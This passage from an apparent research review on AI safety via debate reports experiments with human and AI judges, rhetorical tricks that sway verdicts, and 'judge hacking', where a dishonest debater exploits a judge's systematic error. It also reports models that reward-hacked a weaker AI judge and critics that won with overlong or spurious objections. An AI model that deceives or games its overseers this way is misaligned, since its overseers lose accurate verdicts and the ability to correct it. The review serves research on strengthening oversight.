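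The debates may also have been easier than those an overseer would face. Each question depended on a fact rather than a long chain of reasoning, and no experts checked the statements. Some of the true side's advantage may have come from the model's own opinion. In an earlier paper, Carro and colleagues (2025) found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe.

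### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues formed the panels in the table after the judges had voted, by grouping people who had read the same debate, so the panel members never met. The gain from majority voting was about what one would expect from three independent judges of this quality. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 of the 72 panels, compared with 45 for a simple majority, so there is little evidence yet that the weights matter.

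The members' prior beliefs mattered far more. With weighted votes, panels were right 86% of the time when most members had started with the true general belief, and 44% of the time when most had started with the false one.

Discussing the debate with other people didn't make judges more accurate. In one experiment, small groups talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Six people switched to the right answer during the discussion and seven switched away from it. When two AIs, each arguing for one statement, replaced the other people in the room, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

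Experiments with panels of AI judges suggest how discussion can do harm. Carro and colleagues told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from the true belief and others from the false one, then had them discuss a debate in groups of three or seven. Copies in the minority often gave way to the majority, and those with the true belief gave way more often:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
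|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the mixed panels, wrong minorities gave way more often than right ones. The difference from uniform panels is convincing for panels of seven but could be due to chance for panels of three. The mixed panels also had varied persona prompts, so the difference may not come from the models themselves. When Carro and colleagues required uniform panels of three to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Nobody has shown that human judges who are right but outnumbered give way in the same way, but an organisation can avoid the risk by collecting votes before the judges talk to each other.

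### Debaters who use rhetorical tricks

Debaters trained to win will use anything that sways a judge, including tricks that have nothing to do with the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tricks can change verdicts. They had AIs debate who was guilty in four detective mysteries with known solutions. One AI accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often blamed. Both had to keep to the facts of the story, which the judges hadn't read.

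The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four ways:

- Anchoring gave the judge an early impression that might colour everything afterwards.
- Verbosity made the arguments longer.
- Fallacies added faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon made the arguments sound technical or professional.

The researchers applied each device to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others, so they could separate the device's effect from the effect of being right. Each of 369 people read one debate, gave a verdict and earned a bonus if the verdict was correct.

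On average, the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant on its own. If a liar could gain 8.6 points in debates like those of Carro and colleagues, judges' accuracy would fall from 57.6% to 49%.

This may overstate the danger. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way, so they selected tricks that were likely to work. Only one side used the tricks, whereas in training both debaters would learn them and the effects might partly cancel out. But this may also understate the danger, because a debater that practises against the same judges thousands of times could find better tricks than these four.

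Only 30% of judges could say which side had used a device. Those judges were less likely than the others to choose that side (48% versus 63%), though this may be partly because people who had rejected an argument were more willing to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But each mystery had a fixed speaking order, so the side accusing the culprit may have spoken first in the two easier mysteries.

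People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as a suspect's motive. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might therefore help, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Mistakes that a liar can look for

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, as Carro and colleagues report. Average accuracy can hide this weakness, because the danger depends on which mistakes a debater can exploit rather than on how often judges are wrong about typical claims.

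The debate about prime numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the judge is right about every number up to a million except 91, which the judge thinks is prime but is actually 7 × 13. A liar who claims one prime too many can, in each round, assign the extra one to the half that contains 91. The honest debater has to challenge that half because its count is false, and after about 20 rounds the judge confirms that 91 is prime. The liar would win every time, even though the judge is wrong about only one number in a million.

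In an ordinary debate, if the judge thought 91 was prime, the honest side could correct the mistake by showing that 7 × 13 is 91. The dangerous mistakes are those that further argument can't correct, such as a firm belief that the judge won't reconsider.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries could reduce the risk. A liar facing a jury has to find a claim that most of its members misjudge. If five judges were each wrong about a different, random 1% of a million claims, a liar could exploit about 10,000 claims against any one of them but only about ten against the majority. A jury doesn't help when its members share an error, so if all five believed that 91 is prime, they would be as easy to mislead about it as a single judge. Similarly, in Carro and colleagues' experiment, most panels whose members shared a false belief voted for the wrong side. But the debaters in that experiment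 argued for fixed statements and couldn't search for the judges' weaknesses, so it doesn't show how well a jury would withstand a debater that can.

Debate might fail even with a perfect judge, because a dishonest AI could build an argument so complicated that its opponent can't efficiently find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a new form of debate to deal with it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments and "good human input" as separate requirements for debate to reward the right behaviour.

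### Training with AI judges

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so most experiments that train AIs through debate use an AI judge. In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a Google model to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model judged whether each solution was correct, and its verdicts determined the reward. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model to solve problems without a critic.

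Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before, and the model largely kept the accuracy it had gained. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the last two.

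This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge, without training either model. The judge decided whether answers to programming problems and logic puzzles were correct. In three of five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model, adding a critic made the judge clearly more accurate than consultancy did, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and adding it didn't help.

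The judges in those two pairings also did less checking once a critic was present. Without a critic, one of them worked through the problem independently in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised the critic's view instead. Human reviewers might do the same when short of time.

Combining several verdicts from the same judge might achieve some of the same benefits as debate. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a new version of the 2018 pixel experiment. When the judge never changed, consultancy became less accurate as the AI grew more capable, while debate stayed about as accurate as before. But debate was barely better than combining several of the judge's own verdicts. When the judges could also learn from experience, debate was about as good as consultancy.

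These results are encouraging, but they don't show how well debate would work with human judges. Maths problems and programs have answers that a judge can often check step by step. An AI judge never gets tired, and researchers can ask it for eight verdicts on the same solution, as Kenton and colleagues did. Most importantly, judges respond differently to the same material. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Researchers could not have predicted the results with human judges from either model's result.

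In the human experiments, by contrast, the debaters hadn't trained to win over human judges, so they hadn't had the chance to learn which mistakes people make. The most informative experiment would train debaters on people's verdicts and check whether those verdicts became more or less accurate as training went on.

### Choosing judges, rounds and checks

Anyone setting up debates with human judges can start with a trial on questions with known answers. Judges should record a verdict before and after each debate, and another group should judge the same questions through consultancy. The trial has to be fairly large, because distinguishing 57.6% accuracy from guessing takes about 340 independent verdicts, nearly four times as many as in Carro and colleagues' main debate group.

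The trial can also help select judges by identifying people who give up wrong answers after a debate but keep right ones. It makes sense to ask candidates what they already believe about a topic, because a panel that shares a false belief will probably keep it. Irving and colleagues also suggest that some instructions may make people better judges.

A panel of three judges is a reasonable starting point if the organisation can afford three verdicts per debate. They should have different backgrounds and vote separately. Weighting their votes by confidence is worth trying only if confident judges were right more often in the trial.

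Evidence conflicts on whether more rounds of debate help. Elasky and colleagues found that everything after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference, but in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment an extra round helped make up for a weaker judge. Both used AI judges, so an organisation using people could ask them for a provisional verdict after each round of the trial and stop where accuracy no longer improves. Both debaters should have the same word limit, since length may sway people as well as AI judges.

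Judges should be able to look up any source a debater quotes. Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but only someone who reads the surrounding text can tell whether it is misleading. Hiding the sources is useful in an experiment that imitates a gap in knowledge, but in real oversight it would only make the judge more dependent on the debaters.

To check for bias, the organisation can show the same debate to different judges, with the speaking order reversed for some of them. It can also use Liu and colleagues' method of making one side's arguments longer or more technical to see whether verdicts change. Asking judges to name the evidence that decided their verdict would make it easier to spot verdicts based on style.

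The developer needs to repeat these checks during training because the debaters will keep changing. If judges become more confident while their accuracy on known questions falls, the debaters have probably found a weakness, and the developer should stop using those verdicts to reward them. Judges may never pass these checks on some kinds of question. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that a question has no clear answer, and a judge should be free to accept that argument.
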